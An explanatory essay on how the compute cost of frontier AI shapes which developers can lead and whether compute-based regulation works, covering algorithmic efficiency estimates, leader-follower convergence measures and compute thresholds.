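# How the compute cost of frontier AI affects who can lead and whether it can be governed

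## What is compute intensity, and why might it decide who leads in AI?

Compute intensity is the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability with the methods in use. If it is high, only organisations with very large budgets and many specialised chips can build the most capable systems, whereas if it is low, universities, small companies or even individuals might build them. Much of the debate over who will control advanced AI, and whether governments can regulate it, depends on whether compute intensity will be high or low.

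The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that "compute" can mean either a quantity of calculation or the hardware that performs it. The quantity is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The hardware consists mostly of graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips in data centres.

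Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why people who work on regulation single it out. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy, but chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power.

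### Training a model and running it

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights (or parameters), the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside a neural network. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

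Running the finished model is called inference. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular service gives billions of answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference. Reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have since increased the compute used per answer. Training compute is therefore an incomplete measure of the compute a capability requires, though most debate about leadership and regulation concerns training.

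The largest training runs need so much computation that they are hard to pay for and hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run in its key figures, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The H800, a high-end chip that Chinese developers have used, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 30% of that in practice. At this rate, a hundred thousand H800s would need a little over six months to complete a run of Grok 4's size. If each chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent, the run would cost roughly $700 million to $1.4 billion. This is only an illustration, and reinforcement learning would raise the cost because it uses chips less efficiently.

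The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached at a given time. Developers at the frontier can keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, or they can publish the weights. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights third parties can download and run independently, even if the developer withholds the training data and source code. Third parties can also modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

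### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

The price of reaching any particular level of performance falls over time, for two separate reasons. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe them as two conversions, one after the other. In simplified notation,

p = A(H(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, H converts dollars into operations, and A converts operations into performance, p. Better chips improve H, the hardware price-performance. Better algorithms improve A, the algorithmic efficiency.

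Their main example is image recognition. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, or fourfold over the period. Better algorithms halved the compute required for the task about every nine months, reducing it by a factor of about 40. Together, these give a 160-fold saving, reasonably close to the 200-fold fall in price, with most of it due to algorithms.

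Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation, but only more efficient algorithms lower compute intensity, the number of operations needed. Both affect what a developer can afford, while a regulation that counts FLOP becomes less effective only as algorithms improve.

Researchers often account for algorithmic gains by using effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. If a new technique needs a fifth of the compute of an old one, 10²⁵ FLOP with the new technique are equivalent to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old. The term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to better training data. One Epoch AI researcher estimates the total gain at around tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

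Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. It lowers the cost of a given capability, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). It also lets leaders and followers alike get more capability from the same budget (the performance effect).

### Three costs that people confuse

When someone mentions "the cost of a frontier model", the figure may refer to any of three things.

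One is the cost of reaching a capability before anyone else. This includes the final training run and the work of discovering what to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models it never released. Final runs were also a minority of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

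Another is the cost of reproducing the capability later. A follower knows the goal is attainable, and often roughly how the leader got there, so it can skip many failed experiments. It can also use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it directly lowers only the follower's cost. The lag is the time between the first model at some level of capability and a follower's model at the same level.

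It is unclear how much compute followers save. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies that borrow from the frontier should need fewer experiments and so devote a larger share of their compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not clearly fit it. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

The remaining cost is running a copy. Once the weights exist, duplicating them costs almost nothing, and the user needs only enough hardware for inference. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that a personal computer is enough for some capable open models. But serving millions of customers, or running a very large number of copies at once, still takes data centres, so someone who downloads a model gets its abilities but not the developer's capacity to use them at scale.

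The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how easily the cost of following is confused with the cost of leading. Its R1 model appeared within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. This is evidence that following had become cheap, in one case and on some benchmarks, though many people took it as proof that frontier AI in general had become cheap. The comparison reveals little about what it would have cost DeepSeek to develop a reasoning model first.

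### Three cases for the future

The costs of reaching and of reproducing a capability together define three assumptions that someone might make about the years ahead.

| Case | Reaching the frontier first | Reproducing it later |
|---|---|---|
| High-intensity | Expensive | Expensive |
| Mixed | Expensive | Cheap soon afterwards |
| Low-intensity | Cheap | Cheap |

"Expensive" here means that only a handful of organisations can afford it, and "cheap" means that many can, such as a mid-sized company or a well-funded university group. The line between them isn't sharp. The table omits the case where leading is cheap and following is expensive, because a follower who knows the method can repeat the leader's run with the same number of operations. Secrecy might keep the method from followers, but they would then be held back by a lack of knowledge rather than compute.

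The cost of running a copy of a model can vary within each case, so it does not define the cases. Even in the high-intensity case, a leading developer could publish a model's weights and give the capability to people who could never have trained the model.

Falling costs alone would not bring about the low-intensity case, where a developer can reach the frontier with modest compute. If everyone gets better methods and a bigger budget still buys a better model, large developers move ahead while small ones reach last year's level. For the low-intensity case to hold, either extra compute would have to stop improving frontier models much, or a small developer would need a method that the large ones lack.

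### Two chains of reasoning

Compute intensity features in two political arguments. One holds that expensive training leaves only a few large developers, which authorities can find and regulate. The other holds that cheap training produces so many developers that authorities cannot find or regulate them all. Both arguments are about governability, meaning whether an authority can find, count and restrict an activity at a cost it will accept.

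Every step in both chains is an assumption, even though the chains sound almost self-evident. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) define an assumption as a condition that a proposal presumes to be true. They warn that a false assumption shared by many proposals could undermine entire governance frameworks.

| Link | Expensive-training chain assumes | Cheap-training chain assumes |
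|---|---|---|
| Cost | Frontier capability needs very large training runs | Frontier capability needs only modest compute |
| Developers | Few organisations can pay, so few lead | Compute was the main barrier, so many enter |
| Visibility | Large runs leave traces that authorities can detect | Small runs look like ordinary computing |
| Control | Authorities can make visible developers comply, and the capability stays with them | No other kind of rule can replace rules on chips |

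*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) advocates strict control of AI and describes access to advanced chips as a key means of controlling its development. It still lists the trend in compute requirements for frontier systems among its open research questions.

The cost of compute is an uncertain guide to how many developers can build frontier AI. The Government Office for Science expects that very high hardware costs may concentrate frontier development in big technology companies, but it adds that constraints severe enough to stall progress could let open-weight developers catch up. If training becomes cheap, other barriers may remain. Pilz and colleagues point out that large-scale training is a difficult engineering problem, and that access to chips does not guarantee a powerful model.

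Of the claims about what follows from expensive training, the best supported is that governments can see large training runs. Sastry and colleagues argue that these runs are detectable because they often take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, and that authorities can measure computing power in a way they cannot measure talent or ideas. Compute governance relies on this visibility. It consists of rules that track, count or restrict AI chips and the training done on them. Some of these rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

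The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can increasingly spread training over several sites, which makes them less dependent on one large facility. Authorities also have to deal with the chips already built and running, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of how many of those no one could quickly locate.

The argument from expensive training is weakest in its claim that governments can control AI. The supply chain for AI chips is highly concentrated, and governments can restrict access to chips more easily than access to ideas. But controlling a developer doesn't contain a capability that has already spread through published weights, distillation or theft. Epoch AI expects that any frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The argument from cheap training also goes too far in claiming that governments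 can't control AI, because they could still regulate how people use it or invest in defences against its misuse. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of compute governance, and expect that other approaches will have to deal with the dangers that arise there.

The mixed case combines the start of one chain with the end of the other. Few developers reach the frontier, and authorities can find them, but many more have the same capability soon afterwards. Pilz and colleagues describe something close to this when they conclude that oversight of the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". The length of that time depends on the lag between the first developers and the rest.

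### Why scenario builders have to take a position

A scenario set is a group of contrasting accounts of how the future might go. Planners use these accounts to test whether a policy would work in each, not to forecast what will happen. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 for use across the British government. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier of AI. In Take-Off, the United States controls access to the leading systems, with China close behind.

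Anyone who writes such an account must state or imply how many developers lead and whether rules restrain them. Each claim limits what the writer can consistently assume about compute. Dozens of start-ups can share the lead only if training is cheap or imitation is very cheap, and a treaty can stop dangerous training runs only if the runs are large enough for inspectors to notice. Scenario builders can check such assumptions against each other, which is called a cross-consistency check, but only if they include compute among them.

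Scenarios for advanced AI do not always treat compute intensity as an explicit variable. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), builds its scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether one developer has a clear lead and whether governments have agreed a binding safety framework. None of them covers how much compute a capability requires, but the definition of one parameter depends on it. "Powerful open-weight models" is true if someone has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. This definition works only while compute intensity stays roughly where it was when CFG wrote it. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would match what previously took 10²⁷, and the parameter would still be false even if anyone could download that model.

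CFG's treaty parameter raises the same difficulty. It covers agreements that restrict models above "a certain compute/risk/capability threshold", as though the three were interchangeable. They nearly are when compute intensity is high, because a dangerous model then takes a large training run to build. When compute intensity is low, a treaty with a compute threshold could miss models that a capability threshold would forbid.

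## Does cheaper training help followers or leaders more?

Cheaper training helps both followers and leaders, and which it helps more depends on how one measures the gap between them. In the simplest model, followers can reach any given capability at a lower price each year, but the leader always stays ahead. The value of that lead depends on whether better performance stays valuable or stops mattering beyond some point.

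### One gain in efficiency, two effects

Pilz and colleagues combine their two conversions, from dollars to operations and from operations to performance, in a single function, f_c, which they call compute investment efficiency. It converts an investment i into performance p. "Performance" means a direct technical measure, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is something the model can do in practice, such as solve coding problems, and it may appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

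Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys more performance in year t + 1 than in year t:

f_c(i, t + 1) > f_c(i, t).

Both effects of rising efficiency follow from this inequality. At a fixed investment, the inequality is the performance effect. The access effect follows if performance also rises smoothly with investment. An investment of i now buys more performance than it did last year, so some smaller investment must buy exactly what i bought then.

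Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first described the two effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, for data instead of compute. They examined the intuition that algorithms needing less data would expose data-rich companies to competition from data-poor ones, and found it only partly correct. In their model, a function f turns a quantity of data d into performance. A gain in efficiency replaces f(d) with f(g(d)), where g(d) is always larger than d, as though everyone had received more data. They also assumed that extra data eventually brings diminishing returns. The later arguments that followers will catch up depend on this assumption, but the two effects don't.

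Pilz and colleagues illustrate their model with three kinds of developer: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a smaller AI company, and a compute-limited actor such as an academic group or an individual. Any model above a certain level of performance has "Capability X". At the start, nobody can afford to train one. A first gain in efficiency lets the large investor train one, a second lets the smaller company do so, and a third lets the individual. By then the two larger developers are well beyond X. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add an even more dangerous capability Y, which the large investor already has when the smaller company reaches a dangerous capability X.

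In the example, each developer's spending stays constant, all developers benefit equally from better methods, and each can use only the models it trains itself. In reality, leaders widen the gap by raising their spending and keeping some methods secret, though some narrow it by publishing their models' weights.

### The same lead on three scales

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁴, that neither changes its budget, and that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year for both. After two years, the follower's run uses 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, as much as the leader's did at the start. The leader's run now uses 10²⁸, still 100 times as much as the follower's.

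The effect of that ratio on performance depends on how performance scales with compute. Researchers commonly score language models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest tends to fall as a power of compute. If the reducible loss is L = C^(−0.05), where C is effective compute, the gap in loss between the two developers shrinks from about 0.0130 to 0.0103 in two years and halves about every six years.

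Other measures of the same two models give different answers.

| Measure | Follower and leader at the start | Gap | Follower and leader after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss, L | 0.0631 and 0.0501 | 0.0130 | 0.0501 and 0.0398 | 0.0103 |
| Orders of magnitude, log₁₀(1/L) | 1.2 and 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 and 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Inverse of loss, 1/L | 15.85 and 19.95 | 4.10 | 19.95 and 25.12 | 5.17 |

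The models and budgets are identical in every row, but the gap shrinks on one measure, stays the same on another and grows on the last. If a model's chance of making a mistake at each step of a task is proportional to its loss, L, then the inverse of loss, 1/L, is proportional to the average number of steps it completes before a mistake.

### Why small budgets might catch up

The best-known argument for convergence uses loss as its measure. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a "meek" developer, whose training budget stays at $1,000, with a leader that starts from the same $1,000 and raises its investment about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from chips that deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year and from algorithms that become 2.8 times as efficient. For the relation between compute and loss they take a published estimate,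 L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, in which 1.7 is the irreducible part. After t years the gap is

A × [(g_h g_a)^t C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_h g_a g_i)^t C₀]^(−α),

where C₀ is the initial compute, A is 1070, α is 0.155, and g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment.

The gap starts at zero, widens because the leader's loss falls faster, then narrows because both terms approach zero. With these values, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten. By then the leader spends more than $300 million on a run, while the meek developer still spends $1,000.

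Gundlach and colleagues interpret the gap by asking how much text an ideal observer would need to see to decide, with a 5% chance of error, which model predicts it better. That amount is inversely proportional to the gap. It is about 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 30 after ten years, so the two models become harder to tell apart.

The timing of the peak in the leader's advantage is much less certain than the overall rise and fall. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years. The date also depends on the meek budget, because the years are counted from when that budget was enough for a leading model. For $1,000, that was about 2017. For a budget the size of GPT-2's in 2019, which the paper estimates at $25,000 to $50,000, the advantage would peak in the early to middle 2020s.

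Test scores follow a similar pattern. When Gundlach and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the leader's advantage was small at first, then large, then small again. The advantage lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row, because the chances of getting each answer right multiply.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use converged rapidly on the best models available. But when they compared open models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. Prices are also weak evidence of training costs, since the companies selling those cheap models may have spent heavily to train them.

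A more serious limitation is that the argument applies to models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. As models improve, less remains in the text for them to learn. Reinforcement learning and machine-generated data can teach a model things that human text doesn't contain, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for these methods. Leading developers now rely heavily on them, so the result may not apply to much of current training.

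### Which measures converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson returned to the subject a year later with two co-authors and found that the choice of measure decides the result. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, by factors of a and b a year, with b > a > 1. They call a measure of performance P "meek" if, for every such pair and every starting point C₀,

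P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞.

The measure is "mighty" if the leader's advantage doesn't vanish, even if it settles at a constant rather than widening.

The paper proves two results about measures that never fall as compute rises. Any measure with an upper bound is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, given a technical condition on how steadily it grows. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP raises log log C by only about 0.15. The double logarithm comes from the assumption that the leader's compute grows at a faster exponential rate. Taking one logarithm turns the two growth paths into straight lines that keep moving apart, and taking a second leaves them a constant distance apart.

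Many familiar measures come in pairs, with one member on each side of the boundary.

| Subject | Followers converge on the leader | The leader keeps an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Percentage correct | "Nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) |
| Games and contests | Win rate | Bradley–Terry strength, the score from which win rates follow |
| Long tasks | Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Length of task completed at a fixed success rate |

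Validation loss, which is loss on text held back from training, belongs with the measures that converge.

A percentage score that levels off and a task length that keeps growing can describe the same behaviour. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability e^(−L), where L is the reducible loss. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−LT), so when errors are rare, the share of wrong answers is about LT. Halving that share means halving the loss, which takes about 90 times as much training compute with a scaling exponent like the one Gundlach and colleagues used. The percentage correct soon levels off near 100%, but each further halving of the error rate still brings the model closer to the next nine of reliability, such as from 99% towards 99.9%. The length of task a model can complete at a given success rate is roughly inversely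 proportional to its error rate per step, so it grows as a power of compute.

Tucker and colleagues noted in 2020 that a small improvement in a system's accuracy can make a large difference. Raising the rate at which it performs a task correctly from 99% to 99.9% increases the expected number of successes before the first failure from 99 to 999.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from METR, which evaluates AI models and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In their projection, this length doubles every seven months at the frontier, while a developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at about 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. The gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below 3 points by early 2033. Over the same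 period, the gap in task length grows from about six hours to about 14,000 hours. The researchers describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts, but the contrast between the two gaps doesn't depend on the exact figures.

The right measure depends on what someone wants from the model. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. For that engineer, the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one eventually disappears. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and keeps benefiting from more compute.

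The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, a follower who crosses that threshold late can do nearly as much harm as the leader. But if the harm depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, or on outpacing an active defender, the leader may stay more dangerous.

### What would change the outcome

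**Performance ceilings** favour followers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A voice-control program that recognises only a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. Once a leader reaches such a ceiling, further efficiency gains help it little, while followers can still improve. But the ceiling has to limit the model's usefulness and not just its score, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% accuracy cuts errors tenfold.

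Some products also have little value until they reach a certain level of performance. Tucker and colleagues point out that this is true of self-driving cars as a mass product. An efficiency gain that takes only one or two companies past that level would make the market more concentrated, at least until others followed.

**Winner-takes-all markets** can make convergence worthless to followers. If a government contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the developer in second place earns nothing, however close the scores are. Tucker and colleagues note that an efficiency gain shared by everyone doesn't change the ranking, so the same developer wins. Fogelson and colleagues add that even on a measure that converges, the leader stays ahead by a tiny margin. The leader's advantage is smaller when luck affects each contest, because nearly equal models then win nearly equally often.

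A leader may also keep its customers after it has lost its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues cite Google, which made it harder for users to switch by building its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Early profits can pay for economies of scale, and large companies may earn more from the same improvement, because a 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users. These advantages affect who profits from AI, but they do not stop a follower from training a model with the same capability. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would still face a growing number of developers.

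**Zero-sum competition** can make a small advantage valuable, because each side gains only what the other loses. Pilz and colleagues suggest trading, litigation and competition for audiences as examples. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some direct evidence. In this experiment, AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In two of its four parallel markets, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them.

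*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated price negotiations, where Qwen models with more parameters got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Both experiments support the claim that the better negotiator takes money from the weaker one, but because they compare models of clearly different strength, they don't test whether a very small advantage brings a large reward. Gundlach and colleagues accept that in competitive games a developer with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead, although returns could diminish again as play approaches perfection.

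**Leaders who raise spending faster** can widen the gap for years, even on a measure that eventually converges. In the illustrative case above, if the leader also triples its physical training compute every year while the follower's stays fixed, the gap in loss grows from 0.0130 to about 0.0145 after two years. It peaks shortly before the end of the third year and takes about seven years to return to its starting width. Efficiency gains that grow with scale would also add to the leader's advantage.

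Faster spending can't continue unless revenue keeps up. Fogelson and colleagues note that if revenue falls behind, the gap in compute may itself shrink. They also show that the division between meek and mighty measures still holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence then takes longer.

Followers can raise their spending too, and they have recently gained ground on one popular leaderboard. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines LM Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap to the 50th fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader, a gap at which the leader wins about 64% of comparisons, rose 2.4-fold, so the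 narrowing was not just due to leading companies releasing more models.

These ratings are logarithms of Bradley–Terry strength and have no fixed upper limit. If they rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, as they do in several board games, a leader whose compute grew faster than its rivals' should have kept its advantage. The gap shrank anyway, perhaps because followers increased their own budgets or learned from the leaders' models, or because voters no longer notice the remaining differences. Raman and colleagues suggest a theoretical explanation for convergence, in which diminishing returns leave lagging developers more room to improve and competition gives them a reason to do so. They found that developers improved most where they were furthest behind, but do not claim to have identified the cause.

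The assumption that everyone shares the same efficiency gains fails when leaders use **proprietary algorithms**. Leaders have become more secretive: OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader's efficiency rises tenfold a year but the follower's rises only threefold, the follower in the illustrative case needs just over four years instead of two to reach the leader's old level. Fogelson and colleagues argue that meek models still converge in the long run, as long as some progress is still shared.

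So far, secret methods seem to matter less at the frontier than money does. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much training compute, progress shared across developers, and each developer's own methods contributed to scores on a broad knowledge test. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period studied, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Developers' own methods contributed about a tenth as much as the extra compute.

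Compute efficiency varied much more among smaller models, with some developers up to 61 times as efficient as others. The access effect may therefore be uneven, since only some followers have methods that let them reach an old capability with little compute. Mertens and colleagues relied on uncertain outside estimates for some of the largest proprietary models, but compute remained the main driver of frontier performance when they dropped those estimates. They also left out reasoning models, for which they lacked data on the compute used while answering, and their data end before such models became the norm at the frontier.

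## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The compute needed to reach a given capability probably falls severalfold each year, but published estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold. The follower in the earlier example, with a hundredth of the leader's compute, would reach the leader's old level in just over four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, two years at tenfold, and just over one at sixtyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, uses a range of 3 to 60 times a year and concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering any compute threshold.

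### Two ways to estimate the rate

The more direct method starts with a capability level, such as a score on a set of tests. A researcher lists each model that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date, and fits a line. If the line drops by s orders of magnitude a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^s a year.

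The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a separate line at each of several capability levels. A weighted average of the slopes shows the compute needed falling about 60-fold a year (1.76 orders of magnitude), while the median slope gives 16-fold. The weights were subjective, and the paper's overall forecast for the following year is about 20-fold.

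The other method fits a statistical model that relates compute, time and capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained at different sizes with the same recipe, so that only compute varied. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

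Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a sixfold fall in the compute needed each year. But k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small differences in it change the estimate a lot. The estimated fall is fourfold for Llama 2, where k is 0.20, and twentyfold for Llama 3.1, where k is 0.12. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different.

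The widely quoted figure of a threefold fall per year comes from an earlier statistical model in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the underlying estimate, which is that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

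| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× across the three families |
| MIRI | Models of 2023–2025, including post-training | Fitted lines | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80%, around the guess of 20×) |
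| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The last row is the best guess of Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher who worked on both statistical models. He considers the evidence shoddy but doubts that several different approaches would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet does substantially better on the MMLU exam. Comparing OpenAI's non-reasoning models on that exam implies a gain of two to five times a year.

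### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. The threefold figure covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Later studies capture some of this gain, but developers publish so little about post-training compute that nobody can work out a reliable trend. A study that records a reasoning model's high score but only its pre-training compute will understate how much compute the model required.

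The MIRI analysis also measures the rate at which followers catch up, which is higher than the rate of progress at the frontier if followers can learn from existing models. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled from stronger ones. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for the access effect, since followers will use whatever help they can get, but it is probably too high for predicting how far a leader could go on a fixed budget.

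Differences between laboratories can also look like progress over time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI probably already had more efficient methods when xAI trained Grok 4, but treating the gap as a month of progress would imply a fall of 5¹², or about 240 million, times a year. Such cases can distort fitted lines because each line often rests on a handful of models. In the MIRI data, one capability level implies a fall of 30,000 times a year. Taking the median reduces the effect of these outliers, which is a reason to prefer the figure of 16 to the figure of 60.

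The statistical model in the 2024 study has a related weakness, because it assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the model cannot easily separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Parker Whitfill argued that this bias could make the estimate much too high or too low, and Epoch AI accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

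Test scores probably inflate all these figures somewhat, because developers train models to do well on popular benchmarks and some of the improvement doesn't carry over to other work. A deeper problem is that nearly every estimate assumes a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones, but experiments now suggest that this wasn't true of the most important algorithms.

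### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the measured gains. The 2024 study implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If so, removing the inventions from a modern model one at a time should lower its efficiency.

They began with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, a very small version of the design behind almost all current language models. They replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that determines each neuron's output, saved 17%. A newer way of encoding word order gained 44%, and changing the learning-rate schedule affected efficiency by less than 5%.

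Multiplying the separate savings from four innovations implied a 3.4-fold gain, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, the combined gain was only 1.3-fold. They suggest that an old component performs worse among modern ones than it did in its original setting, so testing components one at a time exaggerates the value of each. Their own experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain and the wider literature for less than another tenfold, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

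They then compared the transformer with its predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before, while a transformer can relate every token in a passage directly to the others. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

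The advantage grew because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises. In the latest version of the paper, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

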